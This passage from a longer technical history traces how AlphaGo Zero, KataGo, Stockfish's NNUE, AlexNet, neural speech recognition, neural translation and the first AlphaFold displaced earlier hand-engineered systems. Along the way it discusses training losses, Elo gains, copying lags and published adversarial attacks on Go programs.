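To choose a move in training, the program runs 1,600 simulations and counts how often the search tried each move. These counts, turned into probabilities, are the search's recommendation, **π**. At the end of the game the program also knows the winner, *z*. In the paper on AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues give the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

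*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**·log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖².

The term (*z* − *v*)² measures how wrong the network's estimate *v* was about the winner. The result *z* is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the network estimated 0.6 and the player won, the error is 0.16. If the player lost, it is 2.56, so the term penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

The term −**π**·log **p** measures how far the network's move probabilities, before any search, were from those the search recommended. In a position with two reasonable moves, the search might give 0.8 to one and 0.2 to the other. If the network gave each move 0.5, the term would be about 0.69. If it gave them 0.8 and 0.2, the term would be about 0.50, the lowest possible value for that recommendation. Training therefore pushes the network to predict, without searching, the probabilities that the search took 1,600 simulations to produce.

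The term *c*‖*θ*‖² is the sum of the squares of all the network's adjustable numbers, *θ*, multiplied by a small constant, *c* = 0.0001. It discourages extreme values that fit the training games too closely and fail on new ones.

The loop could go wrong, for instance by getting stuck on a narrow style of play. DeepMind had the program add random noise to the probabilities at the start of each search, so that it would sometimes test moves it had rated poorly. Each new version of the network also had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best version before it could replace it in generating games. After 36 hours of training, the program outperformed the version that beat Lee Sedol, which DeepMind had trained over several months.

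### Where the rating points came from

Between Fan Hui's opponent and AlphaGo Zero there were two intermediate versions. They make it possible to see roughly when the gains arrived:

| Version | Elo rating | Rise | Main changes | Chips used for playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan (October 2015) | 3,144 | | | 176 GPUs |
| Lee (March 2016) | 3,739 | 595 | Larger networks, more training, value network learns from games played with search | 48 TPUs |
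| Master (January 2017) | 4,858 | 1,119 | Zero's single network and training loop | 4 TPUs |
| Zero (October 2017) | 5,185 | 327 | No human games, hand-made features or rollouts | 4 TPUs |

AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 in online games, used the same algorithm and kind of network as Zero. But it began its training on human games, and it kept the Lee version's handmade input features and rollouts. DeepMind had therefore gained 1,119 of the 1,446 Elo points between Lee and Zero (77%) before it dropped human knowledge.

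Discarding human Go knowledge accounts for at most a modest part of AlphaGo Zero's improvement, which qualifies the story that Yudkowsky and many others found so striking. His side of the argument still holds up fairly well, because showing that a design has displaced accumulated detail only requires that the program do no worse without that detail. Zero evidently lost nothing that the rest of its training could not replace. The breakdown does count against the idea that human knowledge had been holding the programs back.

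DeepMind also tried to separate the effect of the network's structure from that of the training method. It built four versions, with or without residual connections and with separate or merged policy and value networks. It trained all four on the same games from an earlier run of Zero and tested each with Zero's search. The residual design added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added around another 600.

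Together these come to about 1,200 points, slightly more than the whole rise from Lee to Master. All four networks learned from games that the new training loop had produced, so even the oldest design benefited from the loop, and the test can't show how much the loop contributed. The residual networks also had about 40 layers and the others about a dozen, so the residual figure includes the effect of the extra depth that the connections make practical. Merging helped partly because running one network takes less computation than running two, and partly, in Silver and colleagues' view, because serving both purposes made the network learn more general features. The merged network was slightly worse at predicting professionals' moves but better at predicting winners.

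In another test, DeepMind trained Zero's network on human games alone instead of self-play. It predicted 60.4% of the experts' moves on KGS, a record. The self-taught program was worse at predicting human moves but beat the human-trained one within its first day of training. Imitation alone was clearly the weaker method. However, this result does little to explain the 327-point gap between Master and Zero, because Master used human games only as a starting point and then taught itself.

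Those 327 points may have other causes. The version of Zero rated 5,185 had 40 residual blocks (pairs of layers with a link around them) and trained for 40 days. The version that beat the Lee version 100–0 had 20 blocks and trained for three days. DeepMind's paper doesn't give Master's size or training time. If Master was smaller or stopped training sooner, dropping human knowledge may have added nothing, or even weakened play slightly, with Zero's larger network or longer training making up the difference.

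Hardware is also hard to compare. Master played on far fewer chips than Lee but had a higher rating, so playing hardware cannot explain that jump. Self-play, however, needed an enormous amount of compute. At the reported 0.4 seconds per move and an assumed 200 moves per game, playing the 4.9 million games of the three-day run one after another would take about 12 years, so around 1,500 games must have been in progress at any time.

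The ratings may also be inflated, as with Sharp, because the programs mostly played against related programs. DeepMind included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation to limit this, but no human opponent was rated near 5,000 to check the top of the scale.

### Old parts in a new loop

AlphaGo Zero used little of what people had built up in Crazy Stone, Zen, Pachi and Fuego. It had no shape patterns, rollouts or opening book. It even lacked the rule, used by every previous program, against filling in one's own eyes, the protected empty points that keep a group of stones alive. Earlier programs had also been given help with ladders, long chases across the board that beginners learn to read early. Maddison and colleagues had given their network a special input for ladders, and Tian and Zhu had added a separate search for them. AlphaGo Zero had neither. It learned to read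 ladders during training, though surprisingly late, after it had learned much subtler things.

AlphaGo Zero was still given the exact rules, a scoring method, the grid shape of the board and the fact that rotated or reflected positions are equivalent. Most importantly, it kept the tree search, with almost the same rule for choosing moves as the first AlphaGo. The final network rated 3,055 without any search, close to the full distributed program that beat Fan Hui, and 5,185 with it. Search, a method that was already eleven years old, therefore added 2,130 points, more than any step between versions.

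Most of the other parts also had a history. The *Q* + *u* rule adapts one that Christopher Rosin published in 2011. Residual connections came from image recognition. Neural networks had been learning Go from self-play since 1994, though only to a weak amateur level, and the technique of alternately judging a strategy and improving it dates from 1960. In 2014 another group had trained a network on the results of a tree search for Atari video games, but their search never used the network, so neither could improve the other. Plaat calls AlphaGo the culmination of decades of research by many people, and also considers the arrival of deep reinforcement learning in games as great a shift as the one in 2006. Both descriptions seem fair. DeepMind first added a value network that worked on the full board, and then a closed loop in which the network guides the search and the search trains the network.

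Tian and Zhu had even suggested the loop in the conclusion of their Darkforest paper, revised in early 2016. They proposed adjusting the network whenever the search chose a different move from the network's, and training a second network alongside it to evaluate positions. They described this in a few sentences as future work, with no evidence that it would succeed. DeepMind showed that the loop worked and that it could start from random play.

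## How rivals in Go and chess absorbed the new design

DeepMind published how its Go programs worked, and other groups soon had strong programs of their own. Rivals can absorb a new design by rebuilding the system from its description and giving up their old program, or by adding its key idea to the program they already have. Go programmers first tried adding to their existing programs, then mostly rebuilt. In chess, one community rebuilt while another modified its existing program, and by late 2020 the modified program was ahead.

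### Go programmers start again

By March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, many rival Go developers had already added parts of the new design to their existing programs. At that month's UEC Cup, a computer Go tournament in Japan, six of the eight finalists had added convolutional networks for choosing moves. These six included Crazy Stone and Zen, which had been the strongest programs built on the older design.

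Tencent, the Chinese internet company, began a program called Fine Art in the same month. Quartz reported that it had a policy network and a value network like AlphaGo's. A year later Fine Art won the UEC Cup with 11 straight wins, two of them against Deep Zen Go, Zen's neural-network successor. It had also won ten games in a row against Ke Jie, the top-ranked human. So a newcomer passed the old leaders within a year by copying the design that had displaced theirs, though it probably hadn't caught DeepMind's AlphaGo Master.

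According to the American Go Association, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in 2017 that Fine Art and Deep Zen Go used similar techniques and played at around 9 dan, the top professional rank. He expected other companies to learn from DeepMind's next paper, which turned out to be the AlphaGo Zero paper.

They started at once. On 20 October 2017, days after that paper appeared, the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto (2017), in *Zero performance*, told a mailing list that he had already reconstructed the network. He had also timed it on a good consumer graphics card. A move of self-play took him about 9.3 seconds, against DeepMind's 0.4. DeepMind's longest run had played 29 million games, so at an assumed 200 moves per game he would need

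29,000,000 × 200 × 9.3 seconds ≈ 1,700 years.

Pascutto asked someone to tell him that he had missed a factor of 100. Nobody could, but people on the list found ways to reduce the computation. A smaller network would cut it by a factor of about eight, and Pascutto thought that searching a quarter as much per move would cut it by another factor of four. He estimated that ten volunteers could then get some results in a few months. The games played by a small network could later train a bigger one, so starting small would waste nothing.

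The project became Leela Zero. Volunteers ran a program at home that played games and uploaded them to a server. In the documentation, the developers call Leela Zero a fairly faithful reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero and mention fixing one flaw. DeepMind's network received a sheet of ones when Black was to move and a sheet of zeros when White was. Since the network treated everything beyond the board as zeros, it could detect the edge more easily when playing Black. Leela Zero adds a second sheet with the values reversed.

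Tencent produced another copy, PhoenixGo, built by engineers who worked on machine translation for its messaging service WeChat. They used the service's spare computing power, as TechNode (2018) reported, and had a 200-game winning streak by April 2018. The spare capacity consisted of thousands of idle servers with ordinary processors, and the team had no special expertise in Go, according to WeChat Backend Team's *How PhoenixGo Turned AlphaGo Zero into a Champion AI Using Cloud Resources*. At the end of April, PhoenixGo won a tournament in Fuzhou, where it defeated both Leela Zero and Fine Art (*Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go*). That January, Fine Art had given Ke Jie a two-stone head start and beaten him in 77 moves, according to the International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P*.

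Facebook began its own version, ELF OpenGo, in early 2018. One of its developers, Yuandong Tian, had earlier worked on Darkforest, and the team reused Darkforest's code for applying the rules and scoring finished games. Facebook released ELF OpenGo's code and trained network on 2 May (Tian and Zitnick, 2018, *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*). The team first announced a 200–0 result against Leela Zero, then found that they had accidentally given Leela Zero too little time. ELF OpenGo won the rerun 198–2. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) also reports 20 wins in 20 games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

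Rivals needed about a year to turn the first AlphaGo paper into a tournament winner and about six months to turn the AlphaGo Zero paper into a program that beat top professionals every time. None of the rivals' programs played DeepMind's, so these periods only approximate the copying lag, the time a rival takes to match the leader. Tian and colleagues say only that their network was "arguably comparable" in strength to DeepMind's networks of the same size.

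Yudkowsky had suggested that Google's chips or DeepMind's skill might have stopped others from building AlphaGo Zero. The copies suggest that hardware, or the money for it, was the bigger obstacle. Pascutto rebuilt the network in days but then faced 1,700 years of computing, while translation engineers with thousands of spare servers had a strong program within months.

### What the papers left out

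DeepMind released neither its code nor its trained networks, and its papers omitted settings needed to reproduce the work. Tian and colleagues list several, including the constant that scales the search rule's bonus for rarely explored moves. They tested three values for this constant in shortened training runs, and 1.5 worked best.

Another missing setting is the "virtual loss". When many processors search the same tree, the program temporarily counts a loss for any line that one of them is already exploring, so that the others search other lines. Tian and colleagues chose a value of 1. A team copying the design could have used half that value without weakening the program, since 0.5 did just as well as 1, but a version using 0.1 won only 22% of its games against the default, and one using 5 won 30%.

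They also had a problem that no list of settings would have prevented. Early in training, the network overestimated White's chances, so it resigned too soon as Black. This narrowed the range of games it learned from, which could have made the bias worse. They corrected this by training equally on games won by Black and by White.

The biggest gap in the AlphaGo Zero paper concerned compute, since DeepMind did not report how many machines had played the training games. It gave the number for AlphaZero, a simplified successor from December 2017 that also learned chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The figures for AlphaZero, ELF OpenGo and the later program KataGo come from KataGo's developer:

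| Program | Hardware for self-play | Time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (Go) | 5,000 TPUs | Several days | About 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs | 13–14 days | About 74 GPU-years |
| PhoenixGo | Thousands of idle CPU servers | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Leela Zero | Volunteers' computers | Over a year | At least ten times KataGo's |
| KataGo | About 27 GPUs | 19 days | About 1.4 GPU-years |

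A TPU and a GPU do different amounts of work, so the first row is not directly comparable with the others. ELF OpenGo and KataGo used the same model of GPU.

### KataGo and the return of detail

David Wu, who had earlier written the Arimaa program Sharp, created KataGo. It uses AlphaZero's design and starts from random play, but *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) estimates that it learned about 50 times as efficiently as ELF OpenGo. This is a compute-equivalent gain, meaning that ELF's method would need about 50 times as much compute to match KataGo's. After 19 days of training, KataGo beat ELF's final network in 239 of 400 games, a lead of about 69 Elo points.

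Most of Wu's changes would suit other games too. One deals with a conflict in AlphaZero's training. The value network gets only one result from each game, so it would learn more from many quick games. But the policy network needs long searches, because a short search mostly reproduces the network's existing output. Wu had the program run 600 simulations on a quarter of its turns and 100 on the rest. Only the 600-simulation turns became training examples. The average turn then takes 0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225 simulations, so the same compute yields about 2.7 times as many games as running 600 on every turn, but about a third fewer policy examples.

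KataGo also searches unlikely moves a minimum number of times, in case one is better than it looks, then removes the wasted simulations from what the network learns to imitate. Extra "global pooling" layers calculate averages and maximums over the whole board, which no single filter covers. The network also predicts the opponent's reply as well as its own move. Tian and Zhu had used this idea in Darkforest, and Wu applied it to self-play training.

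Other changes draw on knowledge of Go. The network predicts the final score and who will own each point of the board. If it loses a game because it misjudged one corner, the bare result gives no hint of where it went wrong, while the ownership prediction shows the error in that corner. Wu also restored some handmade inputs, including ladders and liberties, the empty points next to a group of stones. (A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.)

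To measure each change, Wu removed it and trained for about two days, then estimated how much longer the weakened version would need to reach the same rating:

| Change removed | Kind | Increase in training time |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing deep and quick searches | General | 1.37 times |
| Forced exploration and pruning | General | 1.25 times |
| Global pooling | General | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | General | 1.30 times |
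| Predicting ownership and score | Go-specific | 1.65 times |
| Handmade inputs and endgame shortcuts | Go-specific | 1.55 times |

The general changes multiply to about 3.6 and the Go-specific ones to about 2.6, for a combined factor of 9.1. On a logarithmic scale, Go knowledge supplied a little over two-fifths of this. Wu does not break down the remaining factor of five or six, but he suspects that several techniques would have shown larger effects in longer tests and that differences in software and hardware account for some of it. His measure of compute is crude, since it counts network evaluations and adjusts for network size.

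No single change in the table doubled efficiency. KataGo's gain seems to have come from accumulating ordinary engineering details within a design that had made the previous generation's details nearly useless. Some of these details were ideas from that previous generation. Wu concluded that AlphaZero can succeed without game-specific inputs but is far from making them obsolete.

### AlphaZero meets Stockfish

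The new design faced a much harder opponent in chess. Stockfish, an open-source program, used alpha-beta search with a hand-written evaluation function that volunteers had refined for years. DeepMind's December 2017 preprint reported that AlphaZero, after only hours of training, won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none.

Chess programmers objected to the conditions of the first match. AlphaZero and Stockfish each had exactly a minute per move, so Stockfish could not save time for difficult positions, as it was programmed to do. The version of Stockfish was also a year old, with little memory for storing positions and no opening book. DeepMind then played a longer match with more normal time limits and published the results in 2018. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost 6 (Tanksley and Wunsch, 2019, *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*).

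The complaints evidently did not account for AlphaZero's win, but the margin was modest. If the 839 draws count as half a win each, AlphaZero scored 57.45%, a lead of about 52 Elo points, compared with about 100 for its 64% in the first match. In Go, DeepMind's single-machine program was nearly a thousand points above Crazy Stone by early 2016. Elo gaps in different games are hard to compare, especially because strong chess programs draw most of their games, but chess programmers clearly had a much smaller gap to close.

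A programmer posting as gladius adapted the Go program Leela Zero to chess and planned to train it on volunteers' computers (*Announcing lczero*). *Leela Chess Zero* (Silver, 2018) reports that by late April 2018 the chess program was playing at a rating of about 2700 on good hardware, roughly the level of a leading human grandmaster. In February 2019 the program won a cup at the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main tournament for chess programs.

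More than two years after AlphaZero appeared, though, ordinary refinement had kept Stockfish level with the best public copy of it, or slightly ahead. Chess for All Ages (2020) noted in July that Stockfish 11, which still used a hand-written evaluation, had recently beaten Leela Chess Zero at TCEC.

### A network that fits the old search

A month later Stockfish adopted a learned evaluation. The technique, called NNUE (the initials of "efficiently updatable neural network" in reverse), came from shogi. Programmers had designed it for ordinary processors and alpha-beta search, so its hardware requirements are very low.

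Alpha-beta search depends on evaluating an enormous number of positions quickly. DeepMind reported that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. If Stockfish had simply called a network as slow as AlphaZero's, it could have examined only a small fraction of the positions it normally did.

NNUE saves time by exploiting how little a move changes. In a simplified version, each input records whether a particular piece stands on a particular square. The first layer has a list of learned numbers for every such combination, and its output **h** is the sum of the lists for the pieces on the board. If a knight goes from g1 to f3, the program does not have to add everything again. It calculates

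**h**′ = **h** − **w**(knight on g1) + **w**(knight on f3),

where each **w** is one of those lists. With 32 pieces and 256 numbers in each list, a full calculation takes about 8,000 additions, while the update takes 512 additions and subtractions. A capture needs one more subtraction. When the search backs out of a move, it can return to the earlier sum. The remaining layers are small, so the program can afford to calculate them afresh each time.

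AlphaZero's network can reuse almost none of its calculations from the previous position. It has dozens of convolutional layers, and each one spreads the effect of a change to neighbouring squares, so after a few layers a single knight move has altered values all over the board.

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the developers trained NNUE on evaluations of millions of positions, which they obtained from moderately deep searches. The network thus learns to give immediately the kind of answer that otherwise takes a search, much as AlphaGo Zero's policy network does. If those searches used Stockfish's hand-written formula, as the earliest ones presumably did, the knowledge in that formula helped train the network that replaced it.

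Stockfish adopted NNUE on 6 August 2020. According to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, it could still examine over 50 million positions a second, about half as many as before. The new version evaluated positions better, which more than made up for the lost speed, and in 60,000 fast test games it was about 93 Elo points stronger than the old one. Stockfish 12 came out that September with further tuning around the network, and was about 130 points stronger than Stockfish 11, according to Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*.

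That gain exceeds AlphaZero's estimated lead in either match, though, as with Sharp, games between related versions may exaggerate it. Even so, Stockfish 11 had already beaten Leela Chess Zero, and Stockfish 12 was far stronger.

The report *The 19th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC19* described the prospect of NNUE as a radical change to Stockfish's architecture. By the definitions used here, NNUE is closer to a new component. The evaluation function was now learned instead of hand-written, but it still passed a number to the same kind of alpha-beta search. Stockfish did not adopt AlphaZero's tree search or policy network, and it did not need a GPU. It also kept the engineering detail accumulated in its search, and it kept Fishtest, the volunteer network that tests each proposed change over thousands of games.

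Stockfish kept its hand-written evaluation at first. A patch in August 2020 restricted NNUE to positions where the two sides had roughly equal material, since the old formula was faster and good enough when one side was far ahead. This made the program up to 10% faster, according to the wiki article *Stockfish NNUE*. As the networks improved, the old formula became less useful. The developers deleted it in August 2023, when it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to the Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. The network thus eventually replaced a large body of accumulated detail, but only the part that evaluated positions.

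One person can now afford to rebuild an AlphaZero-style program. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained one from random play in two and a half days on a single machine with eight GPUs. With 100,000 simulations per move, it scored 53% against a Stockfish 13 limited to 200,000 positions per move. At full speed on a large machine, Stockfish searches that many positions in a few thousandths of a second, so the program is still far weaker than the best engines. Braun also reports that several plausible improvements helped one part of the system without making it play better, which suggests that rebuilding still takes considerable trial and error.

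### Human knowledge that self-play missed

Despite AlphaGo Zero's success, the human knowledge it discarded may still have had some value. Human beginners soon master ladders, but when Tian and colleagues tested ELF OpenGo on 100 ladder positions, it was still making mistakes late in training. Searching four times as deeply reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. The professionals sometimes gained an advantage from these mistakes in their games against it, but they never managed to keep it.

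The better-known evidence comes from deliberate attacks on KataGo. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could not see the weights of KataGo's network, but it could give the network any position and see the output. It used the network during its search to predict KataGo's replies, and it learned only from its own moves so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

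The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. This worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. Wang and colleagues blocked this attack and trained a new adversary, which lets KataGo surround a small group with a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the threat until the whole ring is lost. Trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, the new adversary won over 97% of games against a version that searched enough to be superhuman. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

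Yet the adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo in normal play. A human expert can learn the ring attack and use it without a computer's help, and the attack also works against other superhuman Go programs.

The old hand-written patterns might not have protected KataGo from these attacks. Wu's handmade inputs already marked stones with three or fewer liberties, so they showed the network when the ring was nearly out of room, although by then it may have been too late to escape. The attacks do show that average strength is an incomplete measure of what a program has learned. Amateurs understand something about rings that KataGo did not learn from millions of games of self-play, and its rating against ordinary opponents barely reflects that gap.

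The weakness has been hard to fix. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first, which KataGo's developers had already tried, was to start a small share of training games from positions with rings. The program trained this way never lost to the original adversary. But after further training, which used 8% of the compute spent on the defence, the adversary won 92% of the time with a slight variation on its old strategy. Another adversary used an unrelated trick to make KataGo give away two stones for nothing.

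Tseng and colleagues then trained the defender and attacker alternately for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, still won 81% of games at a search setting well above the superhuman threshold, using another kind of ring. Humans see the variations as similar and find them about equally easy to answer.

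The third defence tested whether convolutional networks caused the weakness, since their filters work on small neighbourhoods and a ring can stretch across the board. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained it to professional strength, but ring attacks beat it too. The researchers now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program whose only opponent shares its blind spots is unlikely to discover them.

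## Displacement in vision, speech, translation and protein structure

In Go, DeepMind's design made most of a decade's work useless, while Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to their chess program and kept its search. Both games have fixed rules and an endless supply of practice games. Image recognition, speech recognition, translation and protein structure prediction are messier, and far more people work on them. In each field we can ask what engineering detail people had built up, by how much the newcomer beat existing systems, how much old work became useless, and how long rivals took to adopt the new approach.

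### Image recognition

The decisive test in image recognition was an annual contest based on ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labelled photographs. From 2010, entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million of these pictures, sorted into 1,000 categories. Each program then named up to five categories for each new picture, and the answer counted as an error if none was right.

The best early entries first described thousands of small patches of the picture using formulas that people had designed. One such formula, SIFT, records which way the edges run in each part of a patch. The programs then combined the descriptions into a Fisher vector, a long list of numbers that measures how the patches differ from typical ones. Finally, a simple classifier learned a weighted sum of those numbers for each category. Teams spent years improving the formulas, the ways of combining the descriptions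 and the compression that made the lists manageable. In 2012 a team from Oxford used two Fisher vectors per picture, each with about 135,000 numbers.

That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet. A single training process set every stage of the network, from raw pixels to the final classifier. ImageNet lists its error as 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training images. The runner-up, from Tokyo, had 26.2%, and the next two teams were within a percentage point of that. AlexNet was the only deep network in the contest, and nobody had entered one in 2010 or 2011, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019).

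Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, call AlexNet nearly identical in architecture to LeNet, a network from 1989. But AlexNet had about 60 million adjustable numbers instead of LeNet's 10,000, and two GPUs trained it in about a week. Koch and Peterson conclude that deep learning took over because it benefited uniquely from large datasets and faster computing, without any major intellectual advance. That is a little harsh, since the Toronto team also credited dropout, a new training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them. Still, a group can evidently overtake its rivals with an old architecture once there is enough compute and data to make it work.

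Most rivals switched to convolutional networks within a year. Judging by the teams' own descriptions in ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013*, 16 of the 18 teams in the 2013 classification contest used them. Nine of those teams beat AlexNet's error rate of 16.4%. The winner, Clarifai, listed a single team member, Matthew Zeiler, and reached 11.7% by averaging several networks. Training one of these networks took ten days on one GPU, which many university groups could afford.

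Copying was also easy because people shared their code. The team from the National University of Singapore thanked Krizhevsky for the core of his program. A group at Berkeley entered an open reproduction of AlexNet called decaf, to give others a version that was easy to use. It had an error of 19.2%, partly because it used a single network without averaging.

Using a convolutional network did not guarantee a good result. Three of the teams that used one had errors above 25%, although their networks had much the same layers as AlexNet. They did slightly worse than the Tokyo group, which had kept its Fisher vectors. Tokyo reduced its error from 26.2% to 24.4% but fell from second place to fourteenth.

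Hand-designed features had not become worthless by 2013 either. Two teams entered the old and new designs both separately and together:

| Team | Older features alone | Networks alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 22.4% | 15.0% | 14.0% |
| Oxford | 23.1% | 17.7% | 15.2% |

Singapore got down to 13.0% with a more elaborate way of combining the two. Its figure for networks alone already came from a combination of six networks, so the older features added something that combining networks had not. Adding almost any different system can help, though, because two systems rarely make all the same mistakes. The older design had also kept improving, and Singapore's 22.4% with it would have easily taken second place a year earlier.

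Networks took longer to win the harder contest of finding every object in a picture and drawing a box around each one. The 2013 winner, from Amsterdam, still relied on hand-designed colour features and used a convolutional network only to adjust its scores. A team from Illinois tried a network with as little extra engineering as possible and came last. The organizers report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) that almost all teams in the overall challenge built on convolutional networks in 2014, and that the best detection score nearly doubled.

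New network designs then displaced AlexNet. The winning entry's classification error fell to 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

### Speech recognition replaces one part

Speech recognition had already gone through one displacement. In 1987 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest between a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University and a statistical system from the company BBN. BBN's system used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a sequence of hidden states, each a fragment of a speech sound. The model learns from recordings how likely each state is to follow another. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". Koch and Peterson report that BBN's system won narrowly, then won decisively against a larger field the next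 year.

By 2009, engineers had spent two decades refining this design. A typical speech recognizer had a pronunciation dictionary, a language model that estimated which words were likely to follow one another, and a hidden Markov model that linked the words to the sound. A Gaussian mixture, which is a sum of several bell-shaped curves, estimated how well each hundredth of a second of sound matched each state of the Markov model.

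Neural networks first replaced only the Gaussian mixtures. This took some arithmetic, because the Markov model needs the probability of the sound *x* given the state *s*, while a network trained to recognize states gives the probability of the state given the sound. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

*p*(*x* | *s*) = *P*(*s* | *x*) *p*(*x*) / *P*(*s*).

The term *p*(*x*) is the same for every state, so the program can ignore it and divide the network's output by how common the state is. Suppose the network gives state A a probability of 0.3 and state B 0.2, but A makes up 10% of all speech and B only 2%. Their scores are 0.3/0.10 = 3 and 0.2/0.02 = 10, so the sound is better evidence for B. The dictionary, language model and search could all stay as they were.

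Researchers had tried this kind of hybrid around 1990 with smaller networks. In 2009 Hinton's students Abdel-rahman Mohamed and George Dahl got strong results with deeper ones on a small set of recorded sentences. Three years later, researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM published a joint account of tests on larger tasks:

| Task | Error with Gaussian mixtures | Error with a deep network |
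|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Bing voice search (whole sentences) | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| YouTube videos | 52.3% | 47.6% |
| Broadcast news | 18.8% | 17.5% |

The network achieved the telephone result with 309 hours of training recordings. The older design needed about 2,000 hours, more than six times as much, to reach 18.6% on the same test. But the gain on broadcast news was small.

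Several companies adopted the networks at almost the same time because the same few people brought them the idea. Microsoft researchers began working with Hinton in 2009, and Dahl and Mohamed both spent time at Microsoft. Mohamed also worked with IBM, and another Toronto student, Navdeep Jaitly, took the method to Google. Each company already had recordings, engineers and a working recognizer, so it had to change only one part of the recognizer to test the networks. Google was using deep networks for voice search on Android phones by 2012.

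So no large company got a long lead over the others. Much of the work done by experts in Gaussian mixtures lost its value, but their employers kept the market. Later systems also replaced most of the remaining parts with neural networks.

### Machine translation

Machine translation changed more completely. The phrase-based systems of the 2000s extracted a huge table of matching phrases from millions of sentences paired with human translations. To translate a sentence, the program cut it into phrases, looked up candidate translations and searched for a good combination and order. A language model checked whether the result sounded natural. Engineers added separate components for word order, word endings and rare names, then tuned how much each counted.

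In 2014 groups at Google and the University of Montreal trained networks to do the whole job. One network reads the source sentence and turns it into numbers, and another produces the translation a word at a time. The first versions squeezed every sentence into a list of fixed length, and Montreal's struggled with long sentences. The Montreal group then added attention, which lets the second network look back at the most relevant source words before choosing each new one. (Attention later became the basis of the Transformer, the design behind most language models.)

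Google's 2014 neural translation network slightly outscored a phrase-based baseline on a standard English–French test, with 34.8 against 33.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best existing system scored 37.0. By 2016, neural systems from the University of Edinburgh were winning or tying for first among comparable entries in most of the language pairs they entered at the field's main annual contest.

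Google published an evaluation of its new system in September 2016. It asked bilingual people to rate translations of sentences from Wikipedia and news sites from 0 to 6. Three of the six language pairs show the range:

| Translation | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
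| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |

The last column divides the improvement by the old system's distance from human translators. For Chinese to English, this is (4.26 − 3.69)/(4.64 − 3.69), or about 60%. This measure can mislead. Chinese to English had the largest rating gain but the smallest percentage in the table, because the old system was so far behind. Google was also judging its own product, and it used isolated sentences, which can't reveal mistakes that only show in a longer text, such as translating the same name in two ways.

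Google itself replaced its phrase-based system, which was one of the largest in the world. The phrase tables and most of the rules around them became useless, but the collections of translated sentences kept their value because the networks learned from them too. Baidu had put a neural translator into service in 2015, and Microsoft introduced one in November 2016. Once the published method was clearly better, the large companies needed about a year or two to rebuild their systems.

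### Protein structure and the first AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, whose order determines the shape the chain folds into. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take years. Since 1994, groups have tested methods for predicting it at CASP, a contest held every two years. The organizers send out the amino acid sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have found, or are about to find, but have not published. They score most predictions from 0 to 100 on a scale called GDT_TS. Random guesses get about 20, a roughly correct overall shape about 50, and a structure with nearly every detail right over 90.

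Academic groups had built up a great deal of detail in their methods for predicting protein structure. Programs such as Rosetta and I-TASSER assembled a structure from fragments of known proteins and used elaborate formulas to judge which arrangements were physically plausible. Researchers also compared related proteins from many species to find positions that tend to mutate together, because such positions probably touch in the folded protein.

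Researchers were using deep learning to predict protein structure before DeepMind entered the field. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, report that the accuracy of contact predictions stayed at about 20% for some 14 years, then rose to almost 50% in 2016 and about 70% in 2018. The 2018 rise came from convolutional networks, and Jinbo Xu's group in Chicago had developed the first major version of that approach.

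DeepMind entered the contest in 2018 with AlphaFold. Its network predicted a range of likely distances between each pair of amino acids, rather than only whether they touched. The program turned these predictions into a smooth measure of how badly a proposed shape fitted them, then repeatedly adjusted the shape to reduce the mismatch. DeepMind had started with a more complicated method that assembled fragments, but found partway through the contest that adjusting the shape in this way was enough.

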